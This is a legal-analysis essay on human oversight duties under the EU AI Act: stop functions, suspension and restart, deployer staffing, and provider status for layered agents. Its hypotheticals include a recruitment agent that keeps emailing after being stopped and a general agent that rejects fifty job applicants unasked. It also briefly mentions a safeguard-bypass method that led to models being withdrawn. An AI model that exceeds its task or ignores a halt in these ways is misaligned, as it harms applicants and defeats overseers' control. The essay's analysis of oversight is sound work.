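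Human oversight now has its own draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to the scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which means providers.

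Judging by its table of contents, DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) seems to address the danger of providers passing too much on to deployers. One clause sets conditions for measures that the deployer implements, and the next deals with limits on residual risk. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, tests for automation bias, and cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Its clause on the transition to a safe state is about a page long at most, so it is unlikely to contain detailed designs for different kinds of system.

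The draft may become final with few changes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the formal vote if the comment stage ends in approval. They leave comments for the next version. If this procedure applies to Part 3, a provider's objection to the safe-state clause may have to wait for the second edition.

Outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders also have to pay to read the oversight draft, with DIN's edition starting at €105.20.

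The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk. In them, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for those systems and the duties of providers and deployers, but these do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A vendor designing a stop function for December 2027 therefore has the Act, a non-binding Spanish guide and a draft standard to work from.

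### Non-compliance after sale

Article 20 requires a provider to act immediately if it considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has sold does not comply with the Act. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and notify the market surveillance authority.

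A stop function that does not work breaches Article 14. If two employers report that the recruitment agent kept sending queued emails after a recruiter pressed stop, the vendor has reason to consider its product non-compliant and cannot wait until the next scheduled release to act. If the vendor hosts the agent, it can repair or disable the agent for every customer at once. If employers run copies on their own servers, the vendor may only be able to send them a patch and a warning.

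A provider that can disable its system remotely can stop it for every deployer at once. The vendor of a recruitment agent, for example, can halt it for all employers, while a recruiter can halt only their own employer's. Article 20 does not repeat the requirement of a safe state, and it does not expressly require the provider to warn deployers before disabling the system. If the provider of the AI that runs the heating network switched it off in every town on a January night, the operators at the control desks might first learn of it from their alarms. The words "as appropriate" in Article 20 should rule out such a shutdown when a slower correction would be safer. A provider that builds a remote off-switch should make it trigger the same shutdown sequence as the overseer's button, including the handover to the backup controller.

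## What the deployer must staff, monitor and suspend

A stop function is useful only if someone is watching the system and is free to use the function. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for that. Before first using the recruitment agent, an employer that buys it must inform workers' representatives and any affected workers, such as staff applying for promotion. It must also arrange its staff and software so that it can follow the instructions for use. While the agent runs, the employer must monitor its operation, have people overseeing it, keep the logs under the employer's control, and tell applicants that the agent is being used on them. If the agent may present a risk, the employer must report this and suspend use.

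### How much freedom the deployer has

Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the provider's instructions call for a daily comparison of scores across groups, the employer can give the job to a central team, a recruiter at each site or an outside contractor, but it cannot make the comparison weekly. An employer that hires a contractor keeps the legal duty, and the contractor's staff would need the power to halt the employer's recruitment, which few employers will want to give them.

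The overseers must be natural persons. A second AI system can watch the agent and raise alarms, but it cannot be the overseer.

The deployer's duty is less clear when the provider's instructions specify staffing. Suppose they say that five full-time employees at head office must do the checks. The deployer could argue that the check is an oversight measure, but that the number and location of the staff are its own to decide. That argument is fairly good for the location but weaker for the number, because the provider may have calculated how many files one person can read properly in a day.

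### Who can be an overseer

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. For the recruitment agent, competence would mean knowing enough about hiring and about the agent to recognise a bad ranking. Training should include practice in using the stop function. Support includes time to read the files, cover during absences, and technical help.

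Authority matters most for stopping the agent. A recruiter who must ask the head of HR before pressing stop does not really have that authority, particularly if the head of HR has a deadline to fill the posts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer, which overlap only partly with the Act's: sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power requires both permission to stop the agent and a button that works. Under the Act, the vendor supplies the button and the employer gives the permission. The Act does not mention the overseer's intentions, but an employer that pays recruiters a bonus for each vacancy filled gives them a reason not to stop the agent.

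Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, despite the weaker AI literacy duty in Article 4. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the burden on companies, especially smaller ones, as the reason for that change. From December 2027, an employer can therefore have many staff who know little about AI, but it cannot assign them to oversee a high-risk system.

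Deployers may need overseers besides the people who use a system every day. *Judges-in-the-loop?* explores what follows if courts assign oversight to the judges who use a decision support system, reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. A judge can reject a wrong output but sees only their own cases. Someone with the figures for every judge is more likely to notice if the system treats one group worse across the whole court. The same is true of recruiters, so a large employer probably needs at least one overseer who sees all the results and can halt the agent for everyone.

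Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility for over-reliance between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency, while Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. Yet the employer, as deployer, sets the workload, and a recruiter with 300 files to approve by evening will over-rely on the agent whatever warnings the vendor puts on the screen. The best legal basis for requiring the employer to reduce that workload is Article 26's requirement that overseers have the necessary "support".

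It is hard to prove that an overseer meets the standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because the settings differ so much. With a checklist, an employer could tick "training completed" for a recruiter who has never halted the agent. An inexpensive compromise would be an unannounced drill in a test environment, in which the employer records whether the recruiter notices a planted fault and how long the halt takes.

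### Monitoring and logs

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, as an organisation, to monitor the AI system on the basis of the instructions for use. Where relevant, the deployer must also give the provider information for its post-market monitoring, even if nothing dangerous has happened. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance count as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they comply with those rules.

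Agents are difficult to monitor because they do so much. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of the agent, while periodic reviews of overall patterns may reveal harm only after it has happened. The paper proposes that a person set rules, constraints and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, inspect the results afterwards and refine the rules. An employer could have the recruitment agent pause whenever the rejection rate for one group exceeds the others' by a set margin. Article 26 allows this if the instructions for use do. The paper presents its method as a complement to live intervention, and the employer would still need someone on duty to respond when the agent pauses.

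The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the same minimum for logs that providers control. Six months is short for hiring, because an applicant who complains after eight months may find that the provider and the deployer have both deleted the record of why the agent ranked them last. However, data protection law also limits how long an employer can keep such records.

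### Stopping, suspending and declining to use

Pressing stop halts a running system. A deployer suspends use when it decides to keep the system out of operation for a time. It can also choose not to use the system in a particular case or at all.

| | Pressing stop | Suspending use | Declining to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 14(4)(e) | Article 26(5) | Article 14(4)(d) for a single case, otherwise the deployer's own choice |
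| Who decides | The overseer | The deployer | The overseer for a single case, management for all cases |
| Trigger | None in the Act, though the instructions may set one | Reason to consider that use as instructed may result in a risk | None needed |
| Whom to tell | Nobody | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Nobody, with an exception for public authorities |

Suppose a recruiter sees the agent sending emails unusually fast and presses stop. If the cause was a large batch that a colleague had approved, the employer can restart the agent and need not tell anyone outside the company. This is sensible, because overseers would hesitate to press stop if they had to report every false alarm to the authorities.

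Suppose instead that the recruiter stops the agent because it has marked down everyone with a career break. The employer has reason to consider that the agent discriminates even when staff follow the instructions. It must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority "without undue delay" (Article 26, European Commission text). Restarting the agent later that day to finish the shortlist would breach the Act. The employer might also have to suspend an agent that nobody has stopped, for example if another customer tells the employer about the fault while the agent is idle.

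The employer's duty to suspend does not depend on proof of discrimination. It is enough that use "may" result in a risk. But the risk must be of the kind in Article 79(1), which uses the definition in the EU's general market surveillance law. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. One odd ranking will not usually meet this threshold. The suspension duty also does not literally apply if the harm arises only because the employer departed from the instructions, for instance if a recruiter has been pasting medical notes into the agent. In that case, the employer is already in breach of Article 26(1) and has to end the misuse.

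The phrase "without undue delay" grammatically applies to the duty to inform, and the Act sets no time limit for suspending use. But it would make little sense to let an employer report a danger at once and keep using the system that causes it. Article 26(10) is more explicit about police who use remote biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a suspect. They normally need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest. If the judge or authority refuses it, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the linked personal data.

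Article 26(5) does not mention a safe state or make an exception where suspension would be more dangerous than continued use. The operator of the heating network should therefore use the stop function, let the backup controller take over, and keep the AI switched off. An operator without a working backup would have to choose between breaching the Act and leaving homes cold, so it needs to arrange one before it starts using the system.

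After a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the deployer must also immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The Commission's 2021 proposal would also have required deployers to interrupt use after a serious incident. The final Act does not repeat this requirement, but an incident will usually give the deployer reason to suspect a continuing risk, and the deployer must then suspend use. These reporting duties do not require the employer to inform applicants, so the 250 people ranked by a faulty agent may never hear about the fault from the employer.

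An ordinary employer will normally report to a national authority. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, oversees certain systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model. But under Recital 31 of the amending regulation, deployers outside that group remain under national supervision.

A deployer does not have to justify declining to use a system, because the Act does not oblige anyone to use AI. A recruiter can read the applications for a sensitive post by hand, and the employer can abandon the agent because it is too expensive. But if a public authority finds that a system it plans to use is missing from the EU database of high-risk systems, Article 26(8) prohibits it from using the system and requires it to inform the provider or distributor.

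### Restarting the system

Article 26 does not specify who may end a suspension or what evidence they need. The most natural reading is that the employer may resume using the agent once it judges that it no longer has reason to consider that the agent presents a risk, without waiting for the authority to reply to its report, unless an authority has ordered otherwise.

The provider's investigation under Article 20 should supply some of the evidence, but the Act does not require the employer to wait for that investigation to end before restarting, or expressly entitle the employer to the full findings. A careful employer would ask the vendor what caused the fault and what changes it made. The employer would then run the corrected agent on the old applications, compare the scores, and restart with one vacancy and a recruiter approving every email.

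Restoring a system in stages is feasible even under pressure. Perez describes how the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US export-control order, which was prompted by a method of bypassing safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. The case arose under different law, and Anthropic had developed the models, whereas an employer that suspends a recruitment agent usually cannot repair it.

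The Act also leaves open who may restart the agent after an ordinary stop. It gives the overseer no veto, so a manager could restart the agent five minutes after a recruiter halts it. If this happened regularly, it would be good evidence that the recruiter lacks the authority that Article 26(2) requires. Employers could avoid this with a short internal rule that nobody restarts the agent until the recruiter who stopped it has explained why and someone other than the manager waiting for the shortlist has agreed to the restart.

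### When the provider runs the system

Many employers will use the agent through an account while the vendor runs the software. The employer is still the deployer, because the definition covers whoever uses the system under their authority, regardless of who owns the servers. It therefore owes all the duties in Article 26 but controls much less of what it needs to fulfil them than if it ran the software itself.

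The employer can suspend its own use fairly easily, by no longer uploading applications, closing its recruiters' accounts and withdrawing the agent's access to the company mailbox. But the agent may still rank applications it already has, or send rejections from the vendor's own mail server. To stop that work, the overseer depends on a control built into the account, which Article 14(4) requires the vendor to supply. If that control fails, the employer can only cut off access, call the vendor and report the fault.

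Monitoring is also harder because the vendor may replace the model overnight, leaving recruiters with an agent that behaves differently from the one they trained on. The vendor may also hold all the logs, leaving the employer with none to keep under its own log-retention duty. Article 12 requires logging that supports the deployer's monitoring, and Article 13 requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. These provisions make it difficult for a vendor to justify giving customers no access, but they do not give customers a clear right to the full logs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers.

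The Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers, but not between the provider and the deployer, so an employer has to negotiate its own terms. It should do so before it depends on the agent. The most useful terms would be a stop control in the account that confirms when the halt is complete, a copy of the logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and a promise not to restart a halted agent without the employer's consent. A supermarket chain can probably get these terms, but a firm with thirty employees will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract or buy another product.

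### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must explain their oversight arrangements in a written assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for assessing creditworthiness or pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as the heating network, are exempt. The Commission's *Recital 96* page includes education, healthcare, social services and housing among these public services. A city council that uses the recruitment agent must therefore carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain does not have to.

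The Article 27 assessment covers how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures in the instructions, which a council could do by copying the vendor's manual and adding a few job titles. Finally, it must set out what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements. This part is the best place in the Act for a deployer to record who can suspend the system and who can restart it, though Article 27 does not expressly require either name.

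The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. It must update the information when it considers that something has changed. The 2026 amendment reduced the paperwork by letting the deployer cross-refer to a data protection impact assessment that already covers the same points. The Commission planned to issue guidelines with a template during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Member states may be able to require more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard for public bodies, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. On that view, a national law could require councils to include a restart procedure.

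### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act or decide based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such members of staff must each compare the images before anyone turns the visitor away.

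"Separately" means the second person cannot just countersign the first person's answer. Under Recital 73, the two may work for different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to record both checks in its logs. If either person disagrees, the stadium cannot act on that match, but the system keeps running.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception has to come from legislation, so a police force cannot grant it to itself because it is short of staff. It covers areas where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Other safeguards still apply, including the rest of Article 14. When police use biometric identification on recorded footage, Article 26(10) also prohibits them from taking a decision that has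 an adverse legal effect on someone based on the output alone. One officer with some other evidence could satisfy that rule, so it protects people less than a second independent check would.

### Enqvist's criticism

In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) examined who would have to oversee what, and when, under the Commission's proposal for the Act. Enqvist found the proposal unclear and incomplete, and warned against relying too much on providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight. The final Act addresses part of this criticism.

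The Act is most specific about who oversees the system. Article 26(2), which had no equivalent among the deployer's duties in the proposal, requires the deployer to assign people and sets four criteria for choosing them. Article 14(4) says they must oversee both the system's operation and its outputs, but not whether a recruiter has to read every ranking or only a sample. The Act is least specific about timing. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which could mean watching constantly or checking the figures every evening. The proportionality rule in Article 14(3) helps a little, but the provider still has to turn it into a schedule.

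Article 26(5) is the best reply to the warning about providers. Even a deployer that has followed the instructions perfectly must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk. The proposal already contained this duty, but required the deployer to inform only the provider or distributor. The final Act requires it to inform the market surveillance authority as well, which makes it harder for a provider to keep a complaint quiet.

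This reply has a weakness, because the deployer relies on the same instructions for its monitoring. If the vendor never thought of career breaks, its manual will not include an instruction to compare the scores of people who took them, and the employer may never find a reason to suspend the system. Enqvist's concern about providers therefore still applies. Lawyers have also continued to find the deployer's duties vague since the Act's adoption. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm newsletter In Principle, describes the Act as clear in calling for human oversight but less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI systems.

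## Who counts as the provider of a layered agent

When the stop button on a recruiter's AI agent fails, the recruiter needs to know which company has to fix it. This is obvious if one firm built and sold the agent, but may not be if several firms supplied the parts. The responsible company can also change after the sale if someone alters the agent.

The European Commission normally treats an agent as an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues therefore speak of two regulatory objects, which separates the model's maker from the agent's provider. But a platform operator, a software vendor and an employer may all have shaped the same agent. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies in the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act identifies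 a system's provider by whose name the system carries, who changed it and who gave it its purpose. A firm that wrote no code can therefore be the provider instead of the firm that did most of the engineering.

### When several components count as one system

Splitting an agent into modules would not avoid high-risk status under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If several AI systems form part of a larger one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, they count as a single system for classification. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, a vendor might split a recruitment agent into one module that turns CVs into a table, another that scores the applicants, and a third that emails them. The table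 module alone might qualify for the Article 6(3) exception for narrow procedural tasks, but the whole agent is high-risk, including that module.

Components that are separable from the high-risk system can stay outside it. An employer might run an interview scheduler independently and give it only the names that a recruiter has already chosen. That scheduler does not affect anyone's assessment. If the agent lowered applicants' scores for replying slowly to the scheduler, the scheduler would contribute to the assessment and belong to the high-risk system.

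One paragraph of the draft seems to go further. Read literally, it excludes from the exceptions any AI system that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one, whether or not the parts jointly influence a decision. A program that only finds duplicate job applications would then become high-risk as soon as an agent could call it. The Commission probably meant only to repeat its general rule. The paragraph cites an earlier one for support, but the number given is that of an unrelated passage on natural persons, which looks like a numbering error.

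The draft's rule on combined systems is about classification, but it also supports the view that a stop must halt the whole agent. If the three modules count as one system when deciding whether the stop duty applies, it would be odd to treat them as separate systems when deciding what has to stop.

Human review does not take a ranking agent out of the high-risk class either, but the draft allows human involvement to count as evidence for one of the exceptions. For example, if recruiters write all the assessments and the software then corrects their wording, this helps show that the software only improves finished work.

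### General-purpose platforms

Many employers will recruit with a general-purpose agent platform, where customers describe a task and connect their own tools, rather than buy a dedicated recruitment agent. Whether the platform is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission interprets broadly in the draft. If the provider's materials present the platform as suitable for all kinds of work and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Prohibiting use for hiring in the terms of service does not help if the platform's website offers a template for screening applicants.

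A platform company that never mentions hiring could therefore have to provide a stop function suitable for hiring. The legal basis for this is debatable. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its materials, and the Act treats foreseeable uses outside that purpose separately, as misuse. The draft's reading is convincing for a company that advertises its agent for "any business task", which includes hiring, but weaker for a company that merely doesn't mention hiring.

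The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to comment on the draft, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a month later than first reported. Article 96, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page, also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The Commission said in December 2025 that it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). By early December 2026, neither the final classification guidelines nor the Article 25 guidelines seem to have appeared, so for now companies have to rely on the text of Article 25 itself.

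### Four versions of the recruitment agent

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*).

| What the employer does | Rule | Who owes the stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the agent and uses it as sold | Article 25(1) does not apply | The vendor |
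| Puts its own name on the agent | Article 25(1)(a) | The employer, unless a contract allocates the duty differently |
| Adds a tool | Article 25(1)(b), if this is a substantial modification | The employer if it is, otherwise the vendor |
| Builds its own agent on a platform that is not high-risk | Article 25(1)(c) | The employer |

When an AI system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, Article 25(3) makes the product's manufacturer the provider if the AI carries the manufacturer's name and either goes on sale with the product or enters service later.

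If a supermarket chain buys the agent and puts its own trademark on it without changing the software, the chain becomes the provider. It is then responsible for a stop function that the vendor designed and that the chain may never have inspected. The vendor remains the provider for its other customers, because Article 25(2) ends its provider status only for "that specific AI system".

The rebranding rule is without prejudice to contracts that allocate the obligations differently. This could mean that the vendor stays answerable to the authorities, or only that a chain that puts its logo on the agent can recover its costs from the vendor. The first reading fits the wording better, because the clause refers to allocating the obligations themselves. The chain should still test the stop button, since an authority may adopt the second reading.

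Under Article 3(23), adding a tool to an agent is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

If the employer connects a calendar that the vendor's instructions list as compatible, the vendor foresaw the change and remains the provider. Suppose the employer instead connects a service that searches the web for information about applicants and adds what it finds to their files. The vendor did not plan for this, and the new information may change the agent's accuracy and how it treats different groups. If the service also keeps searching after a recruiter presses stop, the original button no longer halts the whole system. The change then affects compliance with Article 14, so the employer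 becomes the provider and must provide a stop function that also covers the search service.

Schnurr (2026) discusses a similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. A retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it on existing staff who want promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

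Milder changes are harder to classify, and Schnurr leaves several of them open:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies. This probably alters the assessed purpose if the new jobs call for criteria that the vendor never tested, such as a pharmacist's qualifications.
- HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu. The vendor built the menu, so it should have assessed the range of settings it offers.
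- HR retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications. This depends on whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on how far the results may shift.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model. The vendor may need a new conformity assessment, but the employer stays a deployer because it has changed nothing.

Schnurr notes that the vendor has some control over these outcomes because it chooses how broadly to define its initial assessment. A vendor that tests the agent with twenty tools instead of two does more work before the sale, but its customers can then connect any of the twenty without becoming providers or having to do that work themselves. An employer should therefore ask for the list of assessed tools before buying.

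An employer that becomes a provider this way needs a new conformity assessment. However, Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The employer could rely on the vendor's earlier tests for those aspects, if it can get the results.

An employer might write a standing instruction on a general-purpose platform that tells the agent to compare every CV with the job description and return a ranked shortlist. If the platform was not already high-risk, the instruction gives it a high-risk purpose and makes the employer the provider under Article 25(1)(c). Schnurr stresses that the new purpose triggers this change, even without any technical change to the underlying system. An HR manager could therefore make the employer a provider without writing any code. The employer would owe risk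 management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a stop function, while the platform company still controlled the orchestration software that has to stop. If the platform offers no adequate way to halt the agent, the employer has to build one around it or give up the project.

If the platform was already high-risk because its provider marketed it too broadly, Article 25(1)(c) does not apply. The platform company is then the provider and must provide the stop function, unless the employer rebrands the platform or substantially modifies it. A platform company that wrongly treated its product as low-risk might argue that the employer has taken over its duties, because the rule covers systems that have "not been classified as high-risk". A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would reward the company for its own mistake.

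### High-risk use that nobody decided on

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff, and some HR employees use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Management has not decided to use AI for recruitment. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

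A sensible test would be whether the employer has organised the use. A recruiter who asks the assistant to summarise three CVs has not changed its intended purpose. But if the HR department circulates a prompt for ranking every applicant and expects staff to use it, the employer has adopted a new purpose. An employer that knows its recruiters rank applicants this way every day, and lets them continue, would also find it hard to deny that it has adopted a new purpose.

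Agents can end up performing high-risk tasks with even less human direction. Suppose a manager tells a general-purpose agent to clear an inbox. It finds sixty job applications, decides that ten look promising and emails rejections to the other fifty. A system built to screen applicants would clearly be high-risk. But Article 25(1)(c) applies to people who "modify the intended purpose", and the manager only asked the agent to clear the inbox. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

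If the platform company never consistently excluded hiring as a use, the draft guidelines indicate that it is the provider. If it did so clearly and everywhere, there may be no provider of a high-risk system, and therefore no duty under Article 14 to make the agent stoppable. The fifty applicants would then have less protection than if the employer had bought an agent designed for recruitment. A platform company could largely prevent this by having its software hold any email that rejects a job applicant until a person approves it, but Article 14 would not require it to.

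### What the original provider still owes

When the employer becomes the provider of its copy of the agent, the vendor is no longer the provider of that copy. Article 25(2) still requires the vendor to cooperate closely with the employer, supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and other assistance that the employer can reasonably expect. The 2026 amendment makes this duty more concrete with additions on documentation, known failure modes and test access.

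An employer that had added the web-search service would need to know which processes the original stop button ends and whether the button has ever failed. It would also need a test account to queue a few hundred invented applications and press stop. The vendor can protect its trade secrets, so it might explain the shutdown sequence without handing over the source code. Article 25(2) sets no deadline for providing this information and access, and does not specify who pays for it.

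The vendor may not know that it owes the new provider anything because, as Schnurr points out, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A platform company with thousands of customers can hardly monitor what each of them builds, so in practice the new provider has to ask.

The original provider can exclude the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This suits a general-purpose platform, but not the recruitment vendor, whose agent is already high-risk. The vendor can forbid rebranding and unapproved tools in its contract, and may be able to sue an employer that ignores the ban, but on the natural reading of Article 25(2) it still has to cooperate.

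For a platform company, the exclusion is very useful. If all its materials rule out high-risk uses, the platform stays out of the high-risk class and the company owes no help under Article 25(2) to customers who disregard the restriction. An employer that builds a recruitment agent there anyway owes a stop function and cannot use this provision to demand the information it needs to make one. (The written agreement between providers and suppliers under Article 25(4) has no matching exclusion.)

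The exclusion is badly drafted. It makes all of paragraph 2 inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Read literally, the exclusion would leave a platform company that forbade high-risk use as a provider alongside the employer, which is the opposite of what the company wanted. The rest of the sentence mentions only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, so the legislators almost certainly meant to remove just that duty.

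It is also uncertain how clearly the provider must state the restriction. Schnurr asks where it must appear and whether technical safeguards must back it up. For classification, the draft guidelines already expect consistency across all materials, and the same standard would make sense here. Otherwise a platform company could advertise its agent to HR departments and use a line deep in its terms of service to avoid helping them.

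### Agents that drift

An agent can also change without anyone modifying it. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on past decisions. Over six months it records that recruiters rarely invite applicants who live more than an hour away, and it starts to rank those applicants lower. The code and the model have not changed, but an identical application now gets a different result.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Nannini and colleagues say that such anticipated changes are particularly difficult to distinguish from substantial modifications in agents. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's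 essential requirements.

Article 3(23) supports much of this conclusion. A vendor can easily foresee that an agent with a memory will change, but a note in the file that "behaviour may evolve" does not determine anything in advance. The vendor has to set limits, for example on how far the score of the same CV may move, and check that the agent stays within them. If it cannot check, it does not know whether its customers are still using the agent it assessed or when a new conformity assessment is due.

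But for the purposes of Article 3(23), drift is manageable if the vendor can measure and limit it, even if the vendor cannot trace every change to its cause. The vendor could run the same two hundred test applications through each customer's agent every week and compare the scores. The comparison would show distant applicants slipping down the ranking, even if nobody could find the note responsible. The vendor could then restore an earlier version of the memory.

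Traceability matters more for the other requirements. Under Article 14, overseers should understand the system's limitations and detect anomalies, and a recruiter who cannot learn why the rankings changed will struggle to decide whether to stop the agent. Fixed tests also miss anything their designers did not think of. So Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is right for an agent whose drift the provider neither measures nor limits, but it is probably too strong to apply to every agent whose drift has causes the provider cannot trace.

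Drift does not normally make the employer the provider. Article 25(1)(b) applies to those who "make" a substantial modification, and an employer that uses the memory as instructed has not made one. The vendor, which designed the memory, remains the provider and has to deal with the consequences of drift. It would be different if the employer loaded ten years of old hiring decisions into the memory against the instructions, because that is a deliberate change much like retraining.

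Small updates can add up in the same way. A vendor might adjust its agent every week for two years without any single adjustment being substantial, and end up with a product quite unlike the one it assessed. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on their cumulative effect. The paper appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule on routine updates. The periodic check is still a good idea, because without it a vendor could avoid reassessment by keeping each change small.

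Vendors also test updates on live customers. If the recruitment vendor sends a tenth of all applications to a new model as a test, Schnurr thinks this could count as either research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an applicant whom the experimental model ranks last may miss out on a real job. For high-risk systems, Article 60 separately allows such tests, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

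### Changes in other companies' systems

Drift can also start in another vendor's system. Schnurr describes a hospital that has connected several vendors' AI systems. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data under a plan it declared in advance, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

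If one vendor had sold the hospital the whole chain, that vendor would be responsible for the combined result. Here the hospital connected the systems itself, and each vendor can truthfully say its own product complies. The draft rule on combined systems does not clearly cover this case, because the Commission wrote it for Annex III uses and medical devices normally come under the product route.

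CERRE (2025) accepts that naming one main responsible company before sale avoids duplicated compliance work. But it argues, from the way AI supply chains are changing, that rigid roles become counterproductive after sale, when unforeseen harms are likely and responsibility is more diffuse. This is a fair criticism of how the Act handles information, since the ward, the alarm vendor and the risk-estimate vendor each know something the others need. It is less persuasive for the stop function, because if several companies share the duty to make a system stoppable, each can build a button for its own part and assume that someone else has dealt with the rest.

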